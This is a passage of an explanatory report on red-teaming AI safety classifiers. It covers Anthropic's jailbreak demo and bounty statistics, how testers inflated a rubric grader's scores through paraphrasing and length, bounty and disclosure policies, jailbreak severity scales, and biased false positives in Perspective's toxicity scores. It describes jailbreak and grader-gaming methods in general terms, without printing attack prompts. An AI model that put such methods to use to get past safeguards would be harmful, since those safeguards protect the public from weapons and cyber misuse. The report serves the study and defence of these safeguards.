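| Feedback | After a submission, usually with one retry | During the attack, over many rounds |
| Participants counted | 183 who tried repeatedly and met several blocks | 339 who passed the first question |
| Estimated effort | About 4,700 hours | About 3,700 hours |
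| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The later classifiers may have been weaker, since Anthropic had reduced the false positives considerably, but this comparison does not establish that. Demo participants also got far more feedback and faced fewer questions on a narrower subject. Anyone in the world could join, so a few exceptionally skilled people were more likely to take part.

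### How the grader decides

Someone has to decide whether an answer is detailed enough to count, and thousands of answers are too many for experts to read. Anthropic used a rubric grader, which scores an answer by how many of the details in an unguarded model's answer it contains. Sharma and colleagues describe the process for their own tests:

1. A helpful-only model answers the original question five times.
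2. A language model extracts the key points from each answer and combines those that recur into a list of topics, the rubric.
3. Anthropic scores the helpful-only answers against this rubric and takes their average, α, as the benchmark. A typical answer covers about two-thirds of the topics.
4. If the tester's answer is in code or in another language, a language model rewrites it in plain English.
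5. Another model counts how many topics the answer covers.
6. The answer passes if the count reaches a set fraction of α. In the bounty this was half, rounded up.

If a rubric had twelve topics and the helpful-only answers covered eight of them on average, a bounty answer needed four topics to pass. For its automated tests, Anthropic required only a quarter of α, with a minimum of two topics, but also used a model to check whether the answer addressed the question, which the bounty did not do.

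Bounty participants exploited this weakness. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports relied mainly on "benign paraphrasing" and "length exploitation", which raised the score without making the answer equally useful. Their manual review found many high-scoring answers that would not have helped anyone carry out the harmful task. The partial scores from the bounty therefore probably overstate how much dangerous information participants obtained. The absence of a universal jailbreak is somewhat more convincing, because nobody passed all ten questions even with a fairly lenient grader.

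The demo's grader, a Claude model, also made errors in the other direction by sometimes refusing to grade a submission. It refused about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that about 1% of the refusals on that question would have become passes with a helpful-only grader and better decoding of disguised answers. A rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

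Most people who got a refusal ran the grader again. Anthropic corrected the errors and regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed question seven but not question eight, and the number of people who finished stayed at four. The errors are therefore unlikely to have affected the main result, though they could have discouraged someone at an earlier level. Anthropic does not report how often the grader passed answers that should have failed.

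A separate fault let some people advance without a jailbreak. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported it on the opening day and traced it to the user interface. Anthropic's account of the results doesn't mention the fault, so it is unclear whether any of these people are among the 339.

Answers that passed a level also scored lower than those from an unguarded, or "helpful-only", model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which makes the case for the safeguards on its more capable models, gives average scores for each of the eight questions. Added together, the passing answers scored about 69% as much as the helpful-only ones. Anthropic takes this as evidence that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers.

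The scores are weak evidence for that, though it may be true. Participants moved on once they had passed, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the passing scores add up to about 63% of the helpful-only total. Most answers scored just above the passing mark, and their scores don't show how much higher the participants could have scored. On one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only ones, with 4.8 points to 4.4. The passing score also varied, from 42% of the helpful-only average on one question to 91% on another.

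### What "four of 339" means

The most quoted result of the demo is that four people out of 339 succeeded. According to a footnote to Anthropic's results, the 339 are only those who passed at least one question. Anthropic later described them as people who had circumvented the classifiers on the first question. In total, 13,960 people tried the demo, in more than 800,000 chats and for an estimated 10,000 hours or more.

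| Group | Number | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| Tried the demo | 13,960 | 100% |
| Passed the first question | 339 | 2.4% |
| Passed all eight questions | 4 | 0.03% |

"Four of 339" is therefore the completion rate, about 1.2%, among people who had already got past the classifiers at least once with an answer that the grader accepted. Anthropic chose this group to measure performance against people with some skill, which is sensible because many of the other 13,621, who spent about half an hour each on average, were probably just curious. But the group excludes everyone who failed completely.

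Anthropic estimates that the four finishers each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Together they spent about 200 hours, or roughly 5% of the 3,700 total. The other 335 people spent the remaining 3,500 or so, an average of a little over ten hours each.

Most of the 339 participants must have given up after far less time than even the fastest finisher needed. At most 106 could have spent 33 hours or more, and only if the rest had spent no time at all. The demo tested endurance as well as skill, and the low share of finishers partly reflects how few people will devote most of a working week to such a task. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if all 339 put in that much time.

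These calculations are only as accurate as the total they use. Leike had already reported 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages on 9 February, and Anthropic repeated both figures in its final results, although the demo had run for another day.

The 50-hour average is also limited because it covers only people who succeeded within a week, leaving out anyone who spent, for example, 60 hours and failed. Anthropic still used 50 hours as a rough estimate when it explained the rewards in its later bounty, where the maximum of $26,000 would come to $520 an hour. Only one of the four finishers had an undisputed universal jailbreak, so the demo gives only one example of how long it takes to find one.

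Participants also had more work to do after finding a good strategy. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, and after passing seven, participants needed at least three more hours of active effort for the eighth. Even a strategy that Anthropic counted as universal was therefore not something a beginner could readily use on any question.

### What a fixed target measures

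Anthropic left the demo's classifiers unchanged for the whole week so that people could search for jailbreaks in that particular set. If it had patched each jailbreak as it was found, someone who started on Thursday would have faced a different system from someone who started on Monday, and adding up their hours would have made little sense. A challenge against a fixed classifier gives a clear measure, but only of how much effort a crowd needs to break that version.

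The demo was in some ways easier to break than a live service. Participants could trigger the classifiers as often as they liked without risking a ban or a patch. They could also see the grader's verdicts, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked, which takes far longer and requires skills and materials that most people lack.

In other ways, the demo may have been too easy a test for the classifiers. It lasted only a week, and the prizes were small compared with what a well-funded group could spend. Anyone who wanted to sell a jailbreak or keep it for later had good reason not to take part. The test also covered only a chatbot and a fixed list of questions, although Sharma and colleagues had found that the choice of questions matters a lot.

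The classifiers that Anthropic later put into its products also differed from those in the demo. They were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, and Anthropic warns that they might be less robust than the demo suggests. It expects attackers to adapt, because systems guarded by such classifiers were still unusual at the time and few people had practised attacking them.

Despite its limits, the demo produced a universal jailbreak within a week, after an automated test had found none. In that test, Sharma and colleagues ran 10,000 generated attacks against similar chemical-weapons classifiers, and no single type of transformation got answers to all ten of their questions. They took this as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. When Anthropic presented the successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++, it still described the first generation as having worked "quite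 well". In support, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* cites the automated test, in which the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

### Do partial jailbreaks count?

On the day the demo opened, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak in the invited bounty. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

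Sharma and colleagues back the criterion, and their argument about long processes, with a simple model. An attacker has to complete N steps, each of which must succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success per step with a fully detailed answer and 50% with about half the detail. From their best bounty participant's results, they estimate that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the other 40%. The chance of success per step is then

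0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

The difference between 95% and 77% looks modest, but it compounds.

| Steps | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 2.9-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000-fold |

Sharma and colleagues report an even larger median reduction in their simulation for 50 steps, about 100,000-fold. They call the model illustrative and note that steps in a real process depend on one another, that some are much harder than others, and that a person who gets a bad answer can often notice and ask again. All of the model's success rates per step are assumptions.

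The table also shows that Willison's objection is strongest when the attacker already knows most of the process and lacks only one or a few pieces. The classifiers then reduce the chance of success much less than they do for a process with 50 difficult steps, where a partial jailbreak gives little help. A jailbreak that works on questions about the missing pieces may be all the attacker needs. Anthropic concedes much of this in its safeguards report, which states that protection is lower against threats that need relatively little guidance from a model, though Anthropic considers these less likely than the ones it has focused on.

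The tests were also stricter than Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define it as a jailbreak that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain, but the bounty required all ten. A strategy that got fully detailed answers to nine questions would have met the definition but failed the test. No report came close to nine at that level of detail, so the difference didn't change the result, but it easily could in another challenge.

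Counting only universal jailbreaks is reasonable for judging the danger that worries Anthropic most, a beginner who needs reliable help for weeks, but it is a poor measure of how often the classifiers fail. The paper avoids this problem by also publishing the partial results, which a headline such as "no universal jailbreak" leaves out. Anthropic was still using the criterion in 2026, when Willison noted its claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, one of its newer models.

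A partial jailbreak can be as useful as a universal one for improving a classifier, because it is an example of something the classifier missed. Every success in the bounty was partial, and Anthropic later used the attacks from the bounty to train and test new classifiers.

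## What outside testers report and how reports are ranked

Outside testers also report failures other than partial jailbreaks. Developers respond to some reports by adding a few training examples, and to others by rewriting their rules or fixing software outside the classifier. The evidence a tester has to supply also varies.

| Kind of report | What it should contain | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
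| Single missed detection | The input, the output and the number of failed attempts | Training examples |
| Universal jailbreak | One strategy and its results on many questions | Training data, or the design of the whole system |
| Topic the rules don't cover | Examples and a reason to think them dangerous | The written rules, then the training data |
| Weakness in a language or format | Matching texts with and without the change | Training data or the way the classifier splits text |
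| Fault in the grader or infrastructure | The steps that trigger it | The surrounding software, or a test's results |
| False positive | The blocked text and its harmless purpose | The rules on harmless content, or the threshold |

A single missed detection is weak evidence unless the developer knows how many other attempts the classifier caught, since enough rewording will sometimes get past even a good one. If the first attempt succeeded, the developer has more reason to look for a wider weakness.

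To show that the rules leave out a topic, a tester needs to give an example and argue that it is dangerous. Before a release in 2025, Anthropic ran its classifiers on two public tests of risky scientific knowledge. The classifiers blocked the question or the answer in 64.6% of cases on WMDP and 72.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic had not aimed for 100%, because both tests leave out the most dangerous questions. On questions from Anthropic's own trial about planning an attack, the classifiers blocked the question or the answer in every case. A tester who gets an answer to a hard virology question has therefore not necessarily found a gap in the rules.

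Testers can judge their findings better when they know what a classifier is supposed to block. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity uses its classifiers should stop, such as writing ransomware. The list also names subjects these classifiers don't cover, including fraud and cheating in games. Other classifiers handle some of those subjects.

Reports about a language or format need a fair comparison. A low detection rate in Thai could mean that the questions tested in Thai would be harder to recognise in any language. Robust Intelligence avoided this problem when testing Prompt Guard by running the same 450 prompts before and after a formatting change.

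The classifier may also work correctly while the software around it fails. Anthropic accepts jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as valid vulnerabilities. If its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, Anthropic would consider that worse than a universal jailbreak in circulation, presumably because exploiting the outage would take no skill.

### From report to fix

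Triage means deciding whether a report is valid, how serious it is and who must fix it. Staff begin by repeating the attack, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time and one success may be luck. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty accepts a report of a hijacked AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold saves staff time but excludes attacks worth fixing, such as a hidden instruction that works one time in ten, which would hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read it.

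The next step is to try the attack on other questions. Anthropic's two challenges required answers to every question, but FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, sets a lower threshold. Its announcement *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. By that standard, eight answers out of ten would have been enough in Anthropic's invited bounty. A developer and a tester can therefore disagree about whether an attack is universal even if they agree on every answer it produced.

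Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a lesser category, the minor jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests in or near that margin, whereas a narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific kind of dangerous help. Staff have to consider what the classifier was built to prevent to tell the two apart, because a request it normally blocks may not be dangerous.

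For weapons questions, Anthropic's rubric grader estimates how much of the detail in an unguarded model's answer also appears in the jailbroken answer, but not whether that detail gave the attacker anything new. In cybersecurity, Anthropic also compares the result with what existing tools and weaker models can do, because a jailbreak could produce a complete, accurate answer that any security scanner would have given.

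Staff also need to know whether the method is already public, because that makes a fix more urgent. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. However, testers may not be rewarded for reporting a public method. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's public programme excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known, so a tester who notices that a popular attack still works on a new product may earn nothing, even if the problem is dangerous.

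Anthropic then decides how to respond based on how widely known and how effective the jailbreak is, what resources a fix would require, and how much it would disrupt ordinary users. It can often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days. If an attack exposes a more basic weakness, a new defence or a change to the system's design may take weeks or months.

In 2025, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each jailbreak stayed usable for five days, that would allow at most one every 25 to 50 days. The five days start when the jailbreak becomes public, so slow triage leaves less time for a fix. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks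 as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

### What bounties pay for

Under its 2025 bounty, Anthropic paid $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks that drew out answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It paid more for jailbreaks that got more of the questions answered, and answered more completely.

Testers probably earn far less on average than the $520 an hour that Anthropic's estimate implies for a skilled tester. The public demo produced one undisputed universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, and at that rate a payment of $26,000 would come to about $7 an hour. The best testers can expect more, and weaker jailbreaks also earn something, but a tester has to be confident or very interested in the problem to work on those terms.

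Anthropic also has to compete with buyers who want to use jailbreaks. It looks for signs that universal jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty pays, and would consider raising the rewards if they do. It has since raised the maximum reward, though it's not clear that black-market prices were the reason.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's staff can transfer reports between its public Safety Bug Bounty and its older Security Bug Bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026. A jailbreak that produces only rude language or information that is easy to find online earns no reward. If a report describes a flaw that could directly harm users and includes a practical fix, OpenAI may still pay for it, case by case.

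| Programme | Who can report | What it covers | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks | Up to $26,000 in 2025, $35,000 in 2026 |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | None |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, ways around account controls | For qualifying reports |
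| OpenAI's private biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Biological jailbreaks | Up to $50,000 in 2026 |

These rules affect which failures testers look for. A tester who finds that a classifier performs badly in Tagalog probably can't earn much from either company without turning this into a universal weapons jailbreak. That may take weeks, and they might earn more by looking for a way to hijack an agent. So a developer that receives few reports about Tagalog can't conclude that the classifier works well in that language.

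Contest prizes also draw testers towards particular problems. Gray Swan's latest contest rewards prompt injections against AI agents, with prize money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that these tests require more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to test the leading models. Prizes for agent security may therefore draw some of the most capable testers away from classifiers that block harmful content.

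Several large developers pay nothing for jailbreaks and have no proper channel for reporting them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found no way to describe an attack method and no assurance that anyone would act. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

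SpaceXAI asks people to send such reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

FAR.AI's results make the lack of a channel more worrying, because outsiders had nowhere suitable to report jailbreaks for the models that were cheapest to break. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 in spending. Anthropic and OpenAI paid for jailbreak reports, but four models are too few to show that bounties made the difference, and a company that invests heavily in safeguards is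 likely both to offer bounties and to have models that are harder to jailbreak.

### Anthropic's severity scale

A developer with a good reporting channel must still decide which reports to handle first, and others may disagree. In June 2026, a dispute over the seriousness of one jailbreak led to the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5. When Anthropic announced the model's return on 30 June, it proposed a common framework for rating jailbreaks. It was drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to powerful models for cyber defence. Software companies already have a similar framework, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10.

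In a more detailed draft, Anthropic named the scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It uses four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | Even experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works almost immediately, with little expertise |
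| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. A single output can also be reason enough. A jailbreak that works only once would score zero for breadth, but a low rating would make little sense if it revealed an unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use.

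Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that leads a model to find the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it and the capability gain is zero.

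This rule keeps staff from rushing to block information that is already widely available. But ratings can also fall without any improvement in the safeguards. Suppose two companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each company could cite the other's model as an existing tool, and a jailbreak of either might then score zero. To prevent this, the scale would need a clear rule about which models to include in the comparison.

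A secret jailbreak gets a lower discoverability score than a public one. This is reasonable when deciding what to fix today, but the score may be too low because neither the developer nor the tester can know who else has found the jailbreak. The score also gives developers another reason to prefer confidential reports, because publication would raise the official severity.

0DIN, which runs its own bounty for AI flaws, scores jailbreaks quite differently. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

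score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F).

V is the share of tested companies whose models are vulnerable, M the share of tested models, R the share of subjects to which a tester can adapt the attack, and F the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, an attack works on 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 80%. It scores

10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24) = 6.95.

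The formula has no term for what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak. The attack in the example might rank fairly high at 0DIN and still be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. 0DIN's score is more useful for finding weaknesses that several companies share, while Anthropic's comes closer to measuring the danger a jailbreak adds.

### Who accepts the scale and who objects

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, an industry successor to Anthropic's draft but not yet a settled standard. Kumari, in *AI jailbreak*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes four criteria almost the same as the draft's, each scored from zero to three, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write them.

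The Forum groups capability gain and breadth under severity, and ease of use and ease of discovery under likelihood. An attack gets the top score for breadth if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated areas of cyberattack. It gets the top score for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. A score of zero means that the developer's ordinary policies and security practices should be enough, not that the developer can ignore the report. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

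*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls Anthropic's criteria a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak may do little harm in a customer-service chatbot but a great deal in an agent with access to a company's live systems. CVSS has had this problem in software security. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS scores with a method that also considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw.

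This objection is strong for agents, because the harm they can do depends on the systems they can reach. It matters less for weapons information, which is as dangerous from a customer-service chatbot as from any other product. The developer also can't know every customer's setup, so customers can only use its rating as a starting point.

Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It suggests moving the work to an existing body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that OWASP project, so has an interest in the recommendation. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are represented there too, so the move would reduce the companies' control without removing them from the process.

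Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic setting rules for the whole industry. Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak behind the withdrawal was minor at most, but admits that it knew few of the details. Anthropic based its judgement partly on tests in which weaker models found the same software flaws. Those tests are relevant evidence, but Anthropic had much to gain from a low rating, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat them.

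### Secrecy, publication and legal protection

A tester who disagrees with a developer's rating may be unable to appeal it or even discuss the case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that both companies' 2026 weapons bounties grade reports on criteria that participants can't see. The confidentiality terms set no date after which participants may publish, and OpenAI's terms cover communications as well as findings.

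Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a method should stay secret while it still works, but think the agreements go much further than safety requires. They argue that indefinite secrecy mainly protects the companies' reputations and prevents governments and the public from learning how often safeguards fail.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's strongest example is a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because the bounty terms don't clearly allow a tester to warn the other companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share such information, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to disclose how much they use that agreement.

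Some researchers refuse to take part under these conditions. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign away their right to speak to tell a company about its flaws, especially when it may not pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found that commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were mostly critical of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One user was interested in the work but thought an agreement in this area was "a lot to ask". These comments suggest that companies miss some reports because they require confidentiality, but they don't show how many capable testers stay away.

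Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 has much more open terms. Anyone can report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the withdrawal, rather than to a lower level of risk. That is plausible, but some extra caution could be justified for biology because nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon, whereas a software company can often repair a flaw that a jailbroken model has revealed. This is a stronger reason to keep the model's answers secret than to hide the existence of a jailbreak the developer has already fixed.

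Testing outside an approved programme also carries legal risk. Researchers usually break a developer's terms of use when they try to get harmful answers from a model, even if they only want to report the problem. Many security programmes offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this protection may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from those programmes. A researcher rejected from a bounty programme may therefore have no safe way to test a suspected flaw and report it.

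In 2024, legal scholars warned that a written record of a model's risks could help someone sue its developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this may encourage companies to leave reports unanswered. Their evidence is indirect, since an overworked safety team could also leave reports unanswered. A law that protected honest records of reported flaws, or penalised companies for ignoring them, would reduce that incentive whichever explanation is right.

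Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let testers describe their work in general terms after the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Testers could also inform governments and every affected developer. An independent expert would hear appeals about severity, and the developer would publish how often it overruled the expert.

They also want developers to publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them. This is harder for weapons than for software, because a rubric that lists the important points in a dangerous answer is partly a set of instructions. A developer could publish the passing standard and the method of choosing questions, and let vetted experts see the rest.

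For jailbreaks that affect several companies, Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend an independent clearinghouse that would rate each one, warn all affected developers at once and agree on a publication date. The CERT Coordination Center has handled software vulnerabilities in much the same way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the Center's process.

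Both authors have direct experience of the problem and some interest in the outcome. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might benefit from more demand for outside review. Their case for warning every affected company is still convincing, because a tester can't know which model an attacker will choose. FLARE-AI makes such warnings easier to send, but developers don't have to respond to them.

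Publication dates are harder to set for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. A software company can often correct the faulty code and check that the attack no longer works, but a retrained classifier may block the reported prompt and still miss a close variation. Even a general description published after the fix could help someone find a variation that still works. A clearinghouse would need to test variations of the attack against each company's new version before agreeing to publication.

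## Reports that harmless requests are blocked

Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak bounties don't reward testers for finding that a classifier blocks a harmless question, and testers in a contest just reword a question that gets blocked. Paying for each false positive would be awkward, because developers expect some and anyone could find hundreds. Paying for a pattern would make more sense, such as a whole subject or dialect that the classifier treats as harmful.

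Most people whose harmless requests are blocked are ordinary users. Someone who asks about their medication and gets a refusal can't tell whether a classifier or the model's own training caused it, and may assume they broke a rule. Many will reword the question or give up. In the earlier example of a million chats, the classifier blocked about 1,000 harmless ones. If one in a hundred of those users complained, the developer would get ten messages and could easily take them for isolated mistakes.

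Users often complain where the developer won't see it. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) describes people of colour who lost social media posts or accounts after writing about discrimination. They complained on their personal pages, kept back-up accounts and told one another when someone had been suspended. Jiang and Vosoughi found almost no academic research on these complaints.

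### Perspective's toxicity scores

Outsiders found a pattern of false positives in Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores online comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Jigsaw launched it in February 2017 to help publishers moderate what people write to one another, so it is a forerunner of the classifiers that guard chatbots. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Publishers decide what to do with each comment based on its score. By September, hundreds of publishers were experimenting with the service, according to Fortune (2017).

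The AI Incident Database's *Incident 13*, an entry in a public collection of AI failures, dates the problem to 27 February 2017. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, later read a Wired article based on Perspective's scores and tried some sentences herself. The news site Engadget reported her results in September, in an article that the AI Incident Database has kept. Jiang and Vosoughi list scores from August 2017, including these:

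| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a man | 0.20 |
| I am a woman | 0.42 |
| I am a gay man | 0.57 |
| I am a white man | 0.66 |
| I am a black man | 0.80 |
| I am a gay black woman | 0.87 |

All six sentences are harmless. Words for race raised Perspective's score more than words for sexual orientation did, and even adding "white" to "I am a man" more than tripled its score. Jigsaw told Engadget that it expected false positives and that Perspective was a work in progress.

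West could find the problem because anyone could type a sentence into Perspective and see its score. A reader whose comment disappeared from a newspaper's site would probably have complained to the newspaper, if at all, and might never have heard of Perspective.

### Why "gay" raised the score

Jigsaw's own researchers explained the cause. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in a separate test sample were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was about

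0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

Most of those labels may have been correct, since people often used the word as an insult. But the training data had too few harmless uses for the classifier to learn that the word itself was neutral.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They didn't pay anyone to label them all, but in a check of 1,000, 99.5% were non-toxic. Because toxic comments tend to be short, they balanced the data separately for each range of comment lengths. They also trained a control classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages to test whether any extra text would have helped.

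To test the result, they put identity terms into fixed sentence patterns, half of them toxic, and generated 77,000 examples. They then compared the false-positive rate for each term t with the overall rate and added up the differences:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

A classifier that treats all terms alike would score zero. Compared with the original data, the sum was 29% lower with the balanced data and 5% higher with the random passages. The average AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. This is stronger evidence than Meta gave for its new training loss in Prompt Guard 2, because the random-passage control separates the effect of the chosen examples from the effect of having more data.

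The fix also avoided the usual drawback of raising the threshold. But it covered only words the researchers had thought to check, and they tested it on the same list of words.

### What changed in later versions

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compared Perspective's first version with its sixth, which used this method. One of their measures is the chance that a harmless sentence containing an identity term scores lower than a toxic sentence without it. These are the results for four terms on the artificial sentences:

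| Term | Version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The first version usually gave harmless sentences containing "homosexual" higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences without the word. Version 6 was much better, but it still made a fair number of errors on "gay".

Borkan and colleagues then used 1.8 million real comments, about 450,000 of which people had also labelled for the identities they mentioned. The improvement on this set was mostly in comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most data. Even among these short comments, scores did not improve for those about black and Asian people, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups.

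Public complaints had pointed to race from the start. But Dixon and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common in toxic training comments. "Black" barely stood out, appearing in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments. Jigsaw might have found the gap sooner if it had also tested the new version on the sentences that outsiders had reported.

Borkan and colleagues say that independent analysts and the Perspective team had both shown the bias, but they don't say who found it first. Google publicly acknowledged the mistake in July 2018 in *Fairness matters*, where Hutchinson (2018) blamed it on a lack of variety in the training data and introduced Project Respect in response.

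Outsiders couldn't easily tell what Jigsaw had fixed. In an update to the ConceptNet blog post *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a critic of the service complained that Jigsaw had lowered the scores in its online demo without fundamentally changing the model. The comparison of versions shows that Jigsaw did retrain the model at some point, but a lower demo score could have come from either retraining or the kind of superficial change the critic described.

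When Jiang and Vosoughi tested Perspective again in 2020, they found clear improvements, particularly on the sentences critics had publicised, but other common sentences still produced errors. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* reports a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German. Texts with "as a Black person" or "as a gay" were much more likely to get a high toxicity score than the same texts with other descriptions.

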